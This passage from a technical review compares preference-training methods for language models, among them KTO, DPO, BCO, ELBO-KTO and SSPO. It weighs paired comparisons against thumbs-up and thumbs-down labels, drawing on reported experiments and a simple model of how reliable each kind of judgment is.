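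KTO was ahead of DPO on five of seven test scores and behind on two. The largest gap was 1.2 percentage points, so the two methods performed almost equally.

Single labels have an extra advantage when problems are very easy or very hard for the model. Suppose the model writes eight programs for each problem and 90% of its programs pass. On 43% of these problems, all eight pass, so DPO has no pair to train on. If only 10% pass, all eight fail on the same share of problems, and again there is no pair. KTO can still use all of these programs. It is less certain how much the model learns from them, because when every program fails, it has no example of a working solution.

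### Labels without pairs behind them

DPO can't be used on data where each response has one label and no counterpart unless someone builds pairs first. Experiments on such data therefore compare single-label methods with one another or with the starting model.

Jung and colleagues imitated user feedback by turning UltraFeedback into three thumbs-up and thumbs-down datasets, each with responses from one model (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-70B-chat or GPT-3.5-turbo). Chat prompts had a fair mix of both labels, but question-answering tasks had far fewer thumbs-up. KTO did not improve StableLM-2-1.6B on two of the three datasets. BCO, with its prompt weights, improved both StableLM and Mistral-7B on all three.

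They also varied the mismatch directly by changing how much of the data came from prompts with both a good and a bad response. Most good responses came from chat prompts and most bad ones from short instruction tasks. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both, KTO and BCO without its prompt weights each made StableLM worse than its starting point on the instruction tasks. Full BCO still improved it.

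A dataset of pairs can't contain this mismatch, even after the pairs are split, because each prompt contributes one response to each class. Most of the published evidence comes from split pairs, so their success doesn't necessarily carry over to feedback from a deployed chatbot.

### A language model that doesn't write from left to right

Jindal and colleagues applied KTO to a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in many tokens in parallel. Calculating the exact probability of a response takes too much compute for such a model, so neither KTO nor DPO works unchanged.

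Their method, ELBO-KTO, replaces each log-probability with an estimate of its evidence lower bound (ELBO). It masks random parts of a response and measures how well the model restores them, averaging over four or eight attempts. The difference between the policy's bound and the reference model's replaces the log-ratio. The threshold is the average of these differences over the batch, which needs no extra computation. In three settings, this threshold raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points compared with using no threshold.

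After training with ELBO-KTO, LLaDA-8B-Instruct won 65.9% of comparisons with its original version on KTO-Mix-14k and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. Training for the first result used about 13,500 labeled responses. LLaDA-1.5, which other researchers trained from the same model on about 350,000 pairs, won 57.2% and 60.3%, respectively.

Jindal and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven. They trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, while LLaDA-1.5 learned from other data. Their labels also came from split pairs, so the result shows that KTO's loss works on a new kind of model but doesn't show that 13,500 thumbs-up labels are as useful as 350,000 comparisons. Regardless of the data, each training example needs half as many passes through the model as a pair does, which is an advantage when every probability takes several passes to estimate.

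### A few pairs and many unpaired responses

A developer can combine different kinds of data. Lee and colleagues estimate that an expert comparison costs 10 to 30 dollars, so the 611 pairs in their smallest general dataset would cost roughly 6,000 to 18,000 dollars. Their method, SSPO (Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization), adds 20,786 responses with no preference labels from UltraChat, a public dataset of conversations.

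SSPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. During training, it estimates the score distributions of the preferred and rejected responses in the pairs, and sets the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of them. Unpaired responses above the threshold are labelled good and the rest bad. These labels are unreliable early on, so training begins with all the weight on the pairs. The pairs' weight then decays towards their share of the data, which is about 3% with 611 pairs.

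With 611 pairs, SSPO raised Mistral's length-corrected win rate to 26.7%, compared with 17.0% for DPO and 16.4% for KTO. With ten times as many pairs, SSPO reached 30.0%. On Llama-3, SSPO barely beat KTO with 611 pairs (14.8% versus 14.4%), but beat it by 4 points with 6,113.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the inferred labels, because DPO and KTO were trained only on the pairs, while SSPO was also trained on thousands of detailed answers from UltraChat. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the models were asked about sewing on a button. The KTO model wrote two vague sentences, and the SSPO model wrote numbered steps, much like an UltraChat response on the same subject. Ordinary fine-tuning on those responses might teach the same habit. But Lee and colleagues say their starting models had already been fine-tuned on UltraChat, so imitation is less likely to explain the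 whole gain.

One of their small tests also raises doubts about where SSPO's accuracy comes from. GPT-2 had to learn from a few pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples that people prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. With 10 correct pairs, SSPO reached 84.1% accuracy and DPO 74.3%. But when Lee and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the 10 pairs, SSPO still reached 75.7%. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which word is better, so the 75.7% must have come from something else, such as chance or a tendency the model already had. With 100 pairs, half of them swapped, SSPO's accuracy fell to 56.3%.

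### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Comparisons have an advantage over unpaired labels when people differ in strictness, and a simple model shows how large it can be. Suppose two responses have qualities of 0.5 and −0.5. Each time someone reads a response, they perceive its quality with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. They give a thumbs-up if the perceived quality is above their personal standard, which varies around zero from person to person, also with a standard deviation of 0.5.

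Someone who compares two responses applies the same standard to both, so how high that standard is doesn't affect which one they prefer. The comparison is right 92% of the time, compared with 76% for a single rating. Two people could each rate one response with the same total reading as one comparison. Their ratings would put the responses in the right order in 58% of cases, reverse them in 6% and leave them tied in 36%.

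The advantage disappears if both responses are good. With qualities of 1.0 and 1.2, a comparison identifies the better one just 61% of the time, while each response gets its correct thumbs-up more than 90% of the time. Neither kind of judgment is more reliable in general, because comparisons work best when the two responses clearly differ in quality, while ratings work best when each response is clearly good or bad on its own.

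The experiments above give some idea of how noisy comparisons are. Human annotators and GPT-4 agreed on about two thirds of the OpenAssistant comparisons. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, two OpenAI models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.61 on the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither experiment collected ratings of the same responses, so we can't tell from these figures whether ratings would have been more consistent.

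### Where each kind of data has done better

A developer who already has pairs and a fine-tuned model has little reason to split the pairs into separate labels. With careful tuning, DPO did at least as well as the pointwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, and it doesn't need a threshold or class weights. KTO is a reasonable alternative if the model hasn't been fine-tuned. Ethayarajh and colleagues also recommend KTO for pairs with many errors or contradictions, and their theorem on contradictory preferences supports this.

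Unpaired labels have matched paired preferences when a response can be judged on its own, such as a program that can be run against tests, and when one class is scarce. KTO still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded nine tenths of the good examples. Unpaired labels do worse when the good and bad labels come from different kinds of prompts. In that case, a developer can weight the prompts, as BCO does, or collect a second response to some of them and have people compare the two.

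The main argument for binary labels is that they are much cheaper, so a developer can collect far more of them. None of these experiments tested that argument. The single-label methods trained on the same judgments as DPO or on fewer, and SSPO's additional responses had no human labels. A direct test would spend the same amount of money on comparisons and on individual ratings, train a model on each, and have people judge the results.
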